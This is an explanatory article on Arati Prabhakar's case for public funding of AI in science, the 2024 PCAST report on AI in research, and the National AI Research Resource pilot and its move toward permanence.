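# Arati Prabhakar's case for AI in science and public research

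## Who Prabhakar is and why she wants public money to steer AI

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer and applied physicist who has spent about half of her career in public research agencies and the rest in technology companies and venture capital. From October 2022 to January 2025 she directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and served as President Joe Biden's science adviser. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after she started, and AI took up much of her time. She argues that companies will build the AI that earns money, so the public has to pay for the AI that would speed up drug development and improve schooling and weather forecasts.

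### Career and offices

Prabhakar was born in India, grew up in Lubbock, Texas, and became the first woman to earn a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech, according to Michel's profile *Arati Prabhakar* (2025). She went to Washington in 1984 as a fellow at the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's own source of technical advice. Her first project there was a report on microelectronics, when American chipmakers were just starting to worry about Japan. In the late 1980s she joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and started a programme on lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. By her account, the programme took a technique from impossible to "merely improbable", and the industry then used it for five generations of chips.

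According to MIT News' *A vision for U.S. science success*, Prabhakar directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, from 1993 to 1997. She then held executive posts at Raychem and Interval Research, spent a decade at the investment firm U.S. Venture Partners, and returned to run DARPA from 2012 to 2017.

Prabhakar repeatedly cites two episodes from these years in her case for public money. As chief technology officer of a publicly traded company, she controlled the research budget and found that management meetings were about meeting the current quarter's financial targets. The only way she could help was to spend less. At DARPA, her team persuaded the biotechnology company Moderna to try its mRNA technology on infectious diseases instead of cancer. Washington AI Network's *Arati Prabhakar, chief White House science advisor, calls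 for more federal investment* (2024) quotes the lesson she draws: "We cared about infectious disease when that was not a market." Companies later manufactured and sold the Covid vaccines.

OSTP, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies. It runs no laboratories and has no regulatory power over AI, so its director works mainly by persuasion. In *How does this country do big things?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Prabhakar described how OSTP initiated a May 2023 meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Voluntary safety commitments followed, and 15 companies had signed up by that autumn. Prabhakar was also one of three co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts that writes reports for the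 president. She shares responsibility for its recommendations with the other members.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the administration's main instrument on AI. It gave agencies tasks under existing law, including a PCAST report on AI in research and a pilot of a shared national computing resource for researchers. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. An executive order cannot appropriate money, which is one reason so much of Prabhakar's argument is about Congress and its budgets.

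She spent part of 2025 at the University of California, Berkeley, as an executive fellow in applied technology policy. CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy* describes the fellowship as an eight-month programme for people who already have a career in the field. While there, she took part in a public event about using AI for drugs, schools and weather, Bay Area Science's *Better, Bigger Ambitions for AI*. In December she developed the theme in an essay with Asad Ramzanali, her former chief of staff at OSTP.

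### The argument

Prabhakar said of AI in 2023 that "we have to start by managing its risks," and she has continued to put risks first. She explained why most fully in a July 2024 conversation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published it as *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024). The reason to manage risks, she said, is "to build a stable platform so that you can reach for the stars". In her account, managing risks helps build trust. Many Americans do not trust AI, and until they do, neither its commercial nor its public uses will get far.

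In *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Prabhakar compared AI to medicines before clinical trials. Trials are imperfect, but they let doctors judge when a drug is safe and effective enough for a particular disease. She wants a similar standard for AI, not perfect safety. A model that gives medical advice needs a different test from one that helps with poetry. Nobody yet knows how to run such tests well, and she wants government to fund the research to find out. Managing risk is therefore part of her case for public spending as well as a step that comes before it.

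"Capital moves when you can see profit and growth," Prabhakar told an audience at MIT. In a January 2025 speech published by the White House, she described the idea that industry can do all the research a country needs as one of several "dangerous myths." She welcomes the dramatic growth in industry's research budgets, but said their purpose is still to produce new products, growth and profit, a purpose she called appropriate.

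That leaves what she calls public missions, which are goals that government is responsible for and the market will not meet alone, such as national security, public health and weather forecasts. Some involve no product. In an August podcast, Alchemist Accelerator's *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026), she credited lower smoking rates with doing more than any new therapy to reduce cancer deaths. Smoking among American adults fell from roughly 40% to about 12%, which by her figures saved three or four million lives. Research contributed to the decline, but much of it came from policy and regulation that went against the interests of a large industry.

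History also partly supports her case. Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025), in *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, trace machine learning, neural networks, computer vision and language processing to research that DARPA and other agencies funded from the 1950s onward. This is good evidence that public money can create an industry before investors can see its potential. It is weaker evidence about who should pay today, when the industry exists and far outspends the government, so for now her case has to rest on the public missions. At Brookings, her host, Mark Muro, cited a Stanford count of notable machine-learning models in 2023, which found 51 from industry and 15 from universities.

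She concludes that public investment must shape what AI is for. Many public missions need models that learn from weather sensors or clinical records, while the commercial boom has concentrated on text and images. Somebody has to collect those data, open them to researchers and test the resulting models to a standard that a regulator or forecaster can rely on. In 2024 her office set out seven such missions in a project called AI Aspirations.

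This differs from the older defence of public science, in which government funds basic research and benefits follow on their own. Prabhakar told *Issues in Science and Technology* that this "linear model" was right for 1945 but is too limited now. At Brookings she said more bluntly that good things did follow, but only in certain parts of the country, and that they enriched a small number of people. She wants government to fund basic research and also programmes that start from a goal and work backwards.

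The core of her case hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but her view of the companies did. In 2023 she praised an industry that was "stepping up to its responsibilities"; in August 2026 she said it had asked for good regulation while doing everything possible to make sure there was none. In 2024 she expected generative AI to have "phenomenal implications" for business. By the end of 2025 she and Ramzanali were writing that the result would be "just mid" (slang for mediocre) if AI delivered only productivity gains, chatbots and low-quality content.

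Her political criticism also sharpened after she left office. In office, she had blamed congressional Republicans for budget caps that hurt research. *Zale Lecture and Award 2025* (Qureshi, 2025) reports that she later spoke at Stanford of a crisis for American democracy as well as for science. In August 2026 she spoke of an "attempted authoritarian takeover". Some of the change surely reflects her new position, since she spoke for a president until January 2025 and now speaks for herself.

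### How much money

At Brookings, Prabhakar said the federal government spends nearly $200 billion a year on research and development (R&D). Public and private R&D in the US came to about $800 billion in 2021, or 3.5% of GDP, so the federal share is roughly a quarter. Industry accounts for the rapid growth in that total, while federal R&D has grown more slowly than the economy over the decades. By her count, federal R&D rose 24% under Biden between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, before budget caps stalled its growth.

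She said agencies spend $3 billion to $4 billion of the federal total on AI, or 1.5 to 2%. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, proposed raising this to $32 billion a year, and a Senate working group endorsed the proposal. When Muro asked about it, she answered, "That is exactly the direction that we need to move." The increase would bring AI spending to eight to eleven times its current level. It would then make up 16% of a $200 billion budget, or about 14% if Congress added the money without cutting anything else. She thought the proportion about right but did not estimate what each mission would cost, so the $32 billion is better read as a statement of priority than as a costed programme.

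*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The pledge is not directly comparable with her figure of $3 billion to $4 billion, because it covers awards, datasets and research facilities across several agencies, while hers counted annual spending on AI R&D. Even if the full $5 billion were spent in one year, it would be less than a sixth of the level she supported.

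### Her favourite example

Prabhakar uses customer service to show how little commercial AI offers most people. She and Ramzanali write that an AI system that suggests answers to service staff raised their productivity by 14%, a gain that matters to a chief financial officer. But customers have probably noticed no improvement, and the staff are probably not earning more. In the August 2026 interview, Prabhakar said of the staff, "I bet they're losing their jobs."

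The 14% comes from *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They studied a company that gave its support agents a conversational assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet. Prabhakar calls this a controlled experiment. A staggered rollout is a weaker design, because the agents who get the tool first may differ from those who get it later, but it does show the tool in real use. The later version of the paper covers 5,172 agents and reports an average gain of 15% in issues resolved per hour.

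Gains varied widely among agents. In the working paper, novice and low-skilled agents gained 34%. In the later version, less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents also seemed to learn from the tool and to become more fluent in English.

Several results count against Prabhakar's reading. In the working paper, customers' mood improved and the company kept more of its staff. In the version Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. So customers and junior workers at this company benefited, as well as the finance department.

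The study doesn't support either side on pay and jobs, because the economists had no data on wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of new hires, according to a passage quoted in Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). They thought firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for systems that replace workers altogether. Better retention in the short run is consistent with either response.

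A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gives some support to her complaint about the service itself. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved the interaction between agents and customers but not how well problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. The first finding is close to what she describes. But "hardly anyone but the finance chief gains" overstates the evidence, and her argument doesn't need it. A 15% gain in customer service can be worth having and still matter much less than a treatment for a disease that has none.

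Her view of public distrust draws on the same example. Ian Bergman, who interviewed her in August 2026, worried that the industry was failing to communicate AI's value, and mentioned students who had walked out of graduation speeches by AI leaders. "I do not think this is a marketing problem," she replied. She asked him to imagine a town that had lost its factories to globalisation and automation, and where nobody did anything to help. People there now hear technologists announce that jobs will disappear, and they see friends losing ground despite computer science degrees, which were supposed to guarantee good work. She does not think it is irrational for them to conclude that AI will not work out for them.

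This goes further than what she said in 2024, when she mostly proposed to reduce distrust by managing risk. Safe products would not reassure someone who expects AI to leave them worse off. If she is right, trust also depends on people getting something they value from AI, which gives her another reason to fund the public missions. No evidence yet shows that such projects would change many people's minds.

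### The fight over research budgets

Her dispute with the Trump administration is about the whole research budget, of which AI is a small part. In August 2026 she said that the president's budget proposal of the previous year would have cut federal R&D by $40 billion, but that Congress refused and kept funding flat. Both figures are her approximations, and the cut would have been about a fifth of her estimate of total federal R&D. She accuses the White House budget office of now stopping agencies from spending what Congress appropriated, which she calls "a continuing violation of the law".

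Independent evidence from one agency supports the last charge. Kovac reported that at a July 2026 hearing, members of the House science committee asked Michael Kratsios, who now holds Prabhakar's old post, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants at the National Science Foundation (NSF). They also asked about "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations for 2026. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details. This makes her charge credible for the NSF, but it does not establish a government-wide policy or show that the delays amount to an unlawful refusal to spend.

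Kratsios's reasons are partly about quality. He told the committee that the NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds because fewer grant proposals aim at groundbreaking ideas. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, summarises the wider case Kratsios made in an October interview: science is slowing down, the private sector should play a larger part, AI is changing how research works, and public spending on this scale demands more accountability. Donovan, a critic, considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak.

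Kratsios and Prabhakar both describe the inherited system as one in which government pays for university research and companies turn it into products, and both think it needs to change. Kratsios would give the private sector more of the work, while Prabhakar would have government do more after the basic research is finished. The administration has still pledged $5 billion of public money for AI, but that money is to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Prabhakar thinks this is a mistake, because AI for public missions depends on the data and scientists that the rest of the budget pays for.

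Bergman was sympathetic, but he raised an objection that her case would face under any president. He said American public finances look like a mess. One guest tells him to maintain research funding, and another tells him that the country is "spending $1 trillion every 77 days". Prabhakar answered that Americans should remember what public research has achieved and then decide what the country most needs to do. The reason to fund research, she said, is that "there are things you want to do, things you have to do", and nobody knows how. She named security, health and schools. On health, she said the country needs a different kind of research, not just more of the same.

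Her answer is about priorities and does not address the debt. She proposed no tax or offsetting cut and did not estimate the return. She could have strengthened her case by pointing out that, at Bergman's rate, all federal R&D equals about 15 days of spending, and the rise from $4 billion to $32 billion for AI equals a little over two. Small sums still have to compete with each other, though, and she relies on Congress to choose among them. As DARPA's director, she defended her budget there every year before members who wanted to know "what the heck have you done for me lately". After twelve months she could show them progress but not a transformed military, and they could refuse her the money.

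## The 2024 report on AI in scientific research

PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) is a 62-page report to President Biden on what AI could do for science. The council had briefed him on AI in September 2023. A month later, Executive Order 14110 asked it to report on AI's potential role in research on major societal and global challenges. The order left AI's effects on jobs, schools and national security to other bodies, so PCAST wrote only about science.

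A working group of ten council members drafted the report. The group's leaders were Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and Laura Greene, a physicist and chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida. Four of the ten held senior posts at Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google Cloud, which sell the chips, computing power and models that the report urges government to make more widely available. All 28 council members reviewed the text and approved it on 23 April 2024, and the White House released it on 29 April.

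PCAST's official minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), show Prabhakar playing only a small part. She opened the session by explaining the administration's work on AI and the order's request, and at the end she and her co-chair, Maria Zuber, thanked the working group. The minutes record no comment from her on the findings. She did not belong to the working group, though members of her OSTP staff advised it. So she endorsed the report, but its wording and forecasts are the council's. In one passage close to her own argument, PCAST warned that existing incentives may not draw enough talent to foundational AI research with no clear near-term commercial use.

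### Three ways AI changes research

The report covers seven areas of science. Tao counted eight when he presented it, because he treated drugs and health care separately. He grouped the areas by what AI does in each.

| What AI does | Field | In use by April 2024 | What PCAST hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes candidate solutions | Materials | Predictions of millions of new compounds | Room-temperature superconductors, better batteries |
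| | Drugs | A promising new antibiotic | Treatments tailored to a patient's cancer |
| | Chip design | First drafts of circuits | Designers more than ten times as productive |
| Speeds up simulations | Weather and climate | Some calculations up to 1,000 times faster | A model of the whole Earth |
| | Cell biology | Predicted protein structures | A model of a whole human cell |
| | Cosmology | Fast simulations of theories of the universe | New fundamental theories |
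| Analyses new kinds of data | Social science | Analysis of social media posts | Fairer and more effective public services |
| | Health | Earlier diagnosis of some cancers | Care based on a person's genes and history |

Chip design is the best example of the first of these uses. Each new manufacturing process forces a chipmaker to redesign a library of thousands of "cells", the standard blocks from which engineers assemble a chip. For many manufacturers this takes about 80 person-months. PCAST described a tool that does the job partly by reinforcement learning. The program tries changes to a layout, receives a score for each result, and learns to favour the changes that score well. The tool cut the effort by a factor of more than a thousand, which would bring 80 person-months down to two or three days. Explicit manufacturing rules help because a computer can check every attempt against them.

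In cosmology, AI saves time by replacing most of a calculation. To test a theory of the universe, physicists simulate what a telescope would see if the theory were true and compare the result with real observations. A supercomputer may need a month to follow all the particles, stars or galaxies step by step. A model trained on such simulations learns their larger patterns and produces a close approximation in less than a minute, which is over 40,000 times faster. Researchers can then scan millions of possible theories. They still need the slow simulations to train the model and check its results.

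Materials are harder to design. Researchers have never managed it for superconductors, which carry electricity with little or no loss, or for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They found nearly all the known ones by trial and error. PCAST expected AI to learn from data on existing compounds, predict properties such as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, and rule out poor candidates before anyone spends money making them. It cited Google DeepMind's GNoME project, which had designed millions of materials, nearly half a million of them probably stable enough to grow in a laboratory. "Stable" means that calculations predict that the crystal will not break down into other compounds. Chemists would still have to work out how to make each material and whether it would be useful.

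### Doubts at the meeting

Tao told the council that AI was "already actually transforming pretty much every scientific discipline" (McKenzie 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). Some of his colleagues were more cautious.

Frances Arnold, a chemist and the third co-chair, asked how open resources could also be secure. Greene said this still had to be worked out. William Dally of Nvidia suggested that developers could sign open models cryptographically so users would know nobody had altered them. Signing protects scientists from tampered models, but it does not stop someone from using an intact one to design a toxin. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said scientists themselves must watch for such harms, whether a model is open or not, and that OSTP and other bodies would look at new ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

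The computational biologist William Press described asking a language model to write code for analysing census data, and then asking it how to check the output for bias. The model wrote a second program to do so. Press concluded that today's tools are ethically neutral and can check themselves without the pride of ownership a human would have. His story is weak evidence for this, since a model can repeat in the check whatever mistake it made in the analysis. The economist Jon Levin pointed out that the data behind facial recognition may represent some groups better than others, a problem that such a check could easily miss.

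Arnold also said that users need to be able to question a model and understand what it is doing. Tao proposed pairing AI with separate verification tools. Mathematicians already use formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. When Arnold asked how that would work for materials, Greene said that people must take part at every stage. She added that nobody in her field, which studies materials with strongly interacting electrons, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help to identify new materials. Tao replied that laboratory experiments are the final test for materials. Earlier in the meeting, he had presented the millions of predicted compounds as stable materials that a laboratory could synthesise automatically.

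### What became of the predicted materials

Later evidence mostly favours Greene. In October 2025 Nature reported that more than 18,000 of DeepMind's predicted compounds contain extremely scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, doubt that these could ever be useful. "We found quite a lot of things that were ridiculous," Cheetham said. A project involving Meta that suggested more than 100 materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air met similar criticism.

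DeepMind stands by its paper and told 404 Media that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the materials it predicted. That is good evidence that the method can find real compounds. Those hundreds are at most about 0.2% of the nearly half a million predictions, but nobody has tried to make most of the others, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method fails. The critics objected that most entries in the small sample they examined, though possibly credible, were simple variations on known compounds.

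The claim about automatic synthesis also needs qualifying. Researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. According to Helix, Northwestern University's science magazine, chemists objected that others had already made some of them. The researchers answered that by "new" they meant missing from their databases. Critics also questioned how the laboratory had identified its products from X-ray measurements.

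In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the crystal structures computers propose differ as a group from those chemists have made. This could mean that the computers are finding new kinds of materials or that they are proposing materials nobody can make. Software that predicts whether a compound can be made can't reliably tell us which, because chemists seldom publish their failures and the software has few to learn from. AI has made candidates easy to generate, and laboratory work is now the bottleneck.

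### Whether AI narrows science

PCAST warned of an "AI monoculture", in which research depends on a few companies or model designs and lines of inquiry go unexplored. It expected that wider access to models would prevent this. The largest study of the question also found that research was narrowing, but mainly because of data.

For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and found 310,957, or 0.75%. A second model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal batches of AI papers and other papers and measured how widely each batch was spread.

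The AI batches covered 4.63% less ground at the median, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that many people were working separately around one popular result. Individual scientists who used AI, however, published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and led projects more than a year sooner. Scientists therefore have a strong reason to adopt AI even if their field becomes narrower.

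Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI depended heavily on how much data was available, and hardly at all on a topic's popularity or funding priority. This gives Prabhakar's case some unexpected support, because if researchers go where the data are, a government that collects data on neglected problems can draw them there. Buying more computing power alone could send even more of them to subjects that already have plenty of data.

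The study cannot prove that AI caused the narrowing, and its results for the period since ChatGPT are preliminary. It also compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. Under 1% of the papers used AI, so the overall effect up to 2025 was probably small.

*When AI Meets Science*, a 2026 study of 46 fields, likewise found that AI-based research was more concentrated in a few topics, and also more likely to be retracted. But Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, looked at over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by novelty and citations together. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem introduced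 more new concepts. These findings are compatible, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover fewer subjects.

The effect may also depend on how good the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses economic models by Joshua Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes familiar problems easier to work on, so scientists work on them more. In these models, scientists turn to more novel research only when AI is capable enough. Most of the evidence on narrowing comes from older and weaker systems.

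### AI as an assistant

PCAST put the full replacement of people by generative AI in the "far future". It judged the tools of 2024 "still quite weak at demonstrating true creativity, analysis, or high-level strategic thinking". In the near and medium term, it expected people working with AI to do better science than either could alone.

In mathematics, that judgement was out of date within about two years. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture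 for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her description is hard to reconcile with a picture of AI as a tireless helper that lacks creativity. Tao himself wrote in July 2026 that an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was highly unlikely to have come from brute force.

His advice about verification has held up much better than the council's forecast. OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify, which is the pairing he recommended to Arnold. Mathematics suits AI partly because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, while no such checker exists for a new superconductor.

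Physics lies somewhere in between. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less, and it got 49 right. That is expert work, but a person had already defined the problems, and it falls short of the new fundamental theories that PCAST hoped for. In *AI in Science* (March 2026), the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl still treated AI as a tool for augmenting scientists, and expected it to help more in data-rich biology than in physics. Their view remains reasonable for laboratory science but already looks dated for pure mathematics.

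PCAST also held that people *should* direct research, and no proof can refute that. But the results complicate Prabhakar's division of labour between companies and government. Pure mathematics has hardly any market, yet a company paid for these proofs, probably in part because proving a famous theorem advertises its model. That motive is less likely to lead a company to pay for years of collecting wildfire data.

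### The recommendations and what followed

PCAST's three goals were to empower human scientists, use AI responsibly and share basic AI resources, and it made five recommendations for meeting them. The recommendations were not binding, and the president who had asked for them left office within nine months.

PCAST recommended that agencies holding federal data let approved researchers use more of it, through secure-access programmes that the NSF and the Census Bureau already ran on a small scale. It also wanted agencies to enforce their rules on sharing data from research they fund, and to extend those rules to AI models trained on the data. Of the five recommendations, this one has kept the most support. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for secure computing environments for restricted federal data and a public portal to the same NSF programme. The Genesis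 Mission, which President Trump launched that November to speed up scientific discovery with AI, aims to train models on federal scientific datasets.

PCAST asked funding agencies to be more flexible about how they work with industry and whom they support, so that universities, companies and national laboratories could build datasets and large models together. The partners would agree on intellectual property rights at the start and ensure that commercial incentives matched the public goal. The Genesis Mission continues the collaboration, with the Department of Energy's laboratories at its centre.

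The council's advice on responsible use fared worse. The council suggested that agencies consider requiring grant applicants to explain how they would handle risks such as bias, leaked personal data and results that others cannot reproduce, and how people would supervise any automated step. It also wanted the NSF and NIST to keep funding research on testing accuracy, reproducibility and fairness. McKenzie noted that applicants' plans could follow the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The blueprint never had legal force, and the 2025 action plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. The new administration remained interested in testing whether AI works but reversed much of the emphasis on fairness.

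PCAST also recommended that funders, universities and journals try new ways of working with AI and give scientists more credit for contributions such as well-curated datasets. It said explicitly that the aim should not be to automate as much as possible. The order that created the Genesis Mission goes further toward automation, with AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows.

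The remaining recommendation was to share computing power, data and models through a fully funded NAIRR. Full funding depended on Congress, which had appropriated no dedicated money for the NAIRR by April 2024.

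## The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared supply of computing power, data, AI models and training for researchers and teachers in the United States. The NSF has run it as a pilot since January 2024 and began making it permanent in September 2026, although Congress has not established it in law.

The National AI Research Resource exists because few universities can afford to work on large AI models. Training one takes more specialised chips than most universities own. Renting chips is expensive, and it is also difficult because the big cloud companies often want long contracts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes such contracts as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics". Access to data is a separate obstacle. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals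 and universities build AI*, gives the example of a hospital that has years of records on a rare condition and good reasons to keep them inside its own systems. The university team that could study those records may have no computing power.

Klosowski cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025. Their lead seems to have widened since the 2023 count that Muro cited at Brookings. Academics can do good science without building notable models, but companies now decide what most large models are for, and Prabhakar objects to this.

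### From the task force to the pilot

A 2020 law directed the NSF and OSTP to lead a task force on how to build a national resource. Bates writes in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that the task force published its plan in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot. It estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that would pay for computing and data, and $55 million to $65 million a year would go to the organisation running the resource.

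Executive Order 14110 gave the NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. The agency launched it on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

Prabhakar played a small part in NAIRR. She had been in office for three months when the task force reported, so most of the planning came before her, and the NSF recruited the partners, ran the competitions and awarded the resources. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* quotes her statement at the launch that the pilot would give researchers "access to critical data and compute". Three months after the launch, PCAST, which she co-chaired, urged Congress to fund NAIRR fully.

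### How the pilot works

The NSF divided the pilot into four parts. NAIRR Open gives researchers computing time, models and data for work they can share openly. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supports research that needs privacy or security protection, such as work on medical records. NAIRR Software studies how to make the partners' tools work together, and NAIRR Classroom supports teaching and training.

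Researchers based in the US apply through an online portal and compete for access to particular machines or services. At first the NSF gave priority to research on making AI safe and trustworthy, and to uses of AI in health care, the environment and infrastructure. The research on safety and trustworthiness is close to what Prabhakar wants, which is public research into how to test AI. For instance, doctoral students at the University of Utah used the pilot to check how reliable language models remain after developers compress them to make them cheaper to run.

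The resources come from public agencies as well as private donors.

| Contributor | What it offered |
|---|---|
| NSF | Time on university supercomputers such as Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2 |
| Department of Energy | The Summit supercomputer and machines for testing new AI hardware |
| Department of Agriculture | Data from the Census of Agriculture |
| DARPA | Datasets from its own research programmes |
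| Nvidia, Microsoft | Cloud computing |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Resources matched to individual projects |
| Cerebras | Time on its AI supercomputers, and engineers to help |
| Datavant | Technology for linking health records without exposing patients |
| Allen Institute for AI | Open datasets and models |

David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received one of the early awards, 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. His group used the time to train AI on how proteins interact, including how antibodies attach to other proteins, which is hard to model and matters for designing drugs. Bates was writing less than a year after the pilot began, so he could describe the aims of projects like this but say little about their results.

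Southern Oregon University is a better example of who most needed NAIRR than a Nobel laureate at a large research university. Southern Oregon has few computing resources of its own, and many of its students are the first in their families to attend college. Its staff used Jetstream2, a cloud system at Indiana University, to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning.

By about October 2024 the pilot had made more than 150 awards. In September 2026 NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 recipients, including educators, across all 50 states. These numbers are good evidence of demand, but they do not measure how much science the awards produced or how much of it would have happened without them.

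### Small, donated and hard to apply for

Terence Tao told PCAST in April 2024 that NAIRR was working as a "small" pilot on donated resources. Baker's award illustrates the scale. If his 5,000 hours were on a single server, they amount to one machine running for about seven months. A company with 100,000 AI chips uses 5,000 chip-hours in three minutes. The comparison is rough because a server can hold several chips, but even ten times as many chip-hours would take the company only half an hour.

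At the same meeting, William Dally of Nvidia warned that the US could lose its lead in AI research through underinvestment, and said India had just announced $1.2 billion for national AI infrastructure. Nvidia stood to gain from such spending, but Dally's comparison is fair because the US had planned a larger system and had not funded it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2021 that building a national resource on those companies' services would entrench their power. Companies that donate to the resource can also withdraw or give only what suits them. A researcher who depends on a company's free service may hesitate to publish unflattering results about its models. All four companies whose staff sat on PCAST's AI working group are partners in the pilot.

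Supporters can reasonably answer that without the gifts, many of these researchers would have had no access to the newest commercial systems, and that it is hard to test a company's model independently without access to it. They can also point out that much of the pilot's computing comes from publicly funded machines. The NSF planned to open another, Horizon, in Texas in 2026, with a hundred times the AI capacity of Frontera, its largest system when Bates wrote. Public machines like Horizon would weaken the objection far more than any promise from the donors. Klosowski suggests that universities could also lend each other idle computing time, if each gets something back for its electricity and staff.

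Andrea Goldsmith, an electrical engineer on PCAST, asked her PCAST colleagues how people without computing power would share in the benefits of AI. Tao said NAIRR existed for that purpose, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft added that regions with little computing power would get priority. Goldsmith replied that writing a proposal for computing time is difficult, so the application could keep out the people NAIRR was supposed to reach. A small college may lack the regular proposal writers that a well-funded department might have.

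Tao answered that NAIRR could offer pretrained scientific models, which he called a longer-term goal. Adapting one takes much less computing power than training a new one, so researchers would need to request less, though the request would not necessarily be easier to write. The plans for the permanent programme address Goldsmith's point more directly, with a single national portal, clearer procedures and people to help applicants.

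### Permanent, but not yet in law

After taking office, Trump revoked the order that had created the NAIRR pilot, but an NSF spokesman confirmed in 2025 that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. That July, the AI Action Plan endorsed NAIRR and called for more access to private companies' computing, models and data, and for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it.

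The plan also proposed a financial market for computing power, where buyers could pay for a short period at the current price or fix a price in advance, as they can with oil or grain. This might help a laboratory that has money but cannot sign a long contract, though it would do little for a college with no computing budget.

Other parts of the plan come closer to what Prabhakar wants. The plan recommended automated laboratories because AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments to test them, a problem that arose with DeepMind's predicted materials. It asked agencies judging new proposals to give researchers credit for datasets they had already released. Like Prabhakar, it called for investment in the science of evaluating AI models.

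In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run the permanent programme. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) set a deadline of 4 February 2026 for full proposals. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the five-year, $35 million award and would run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

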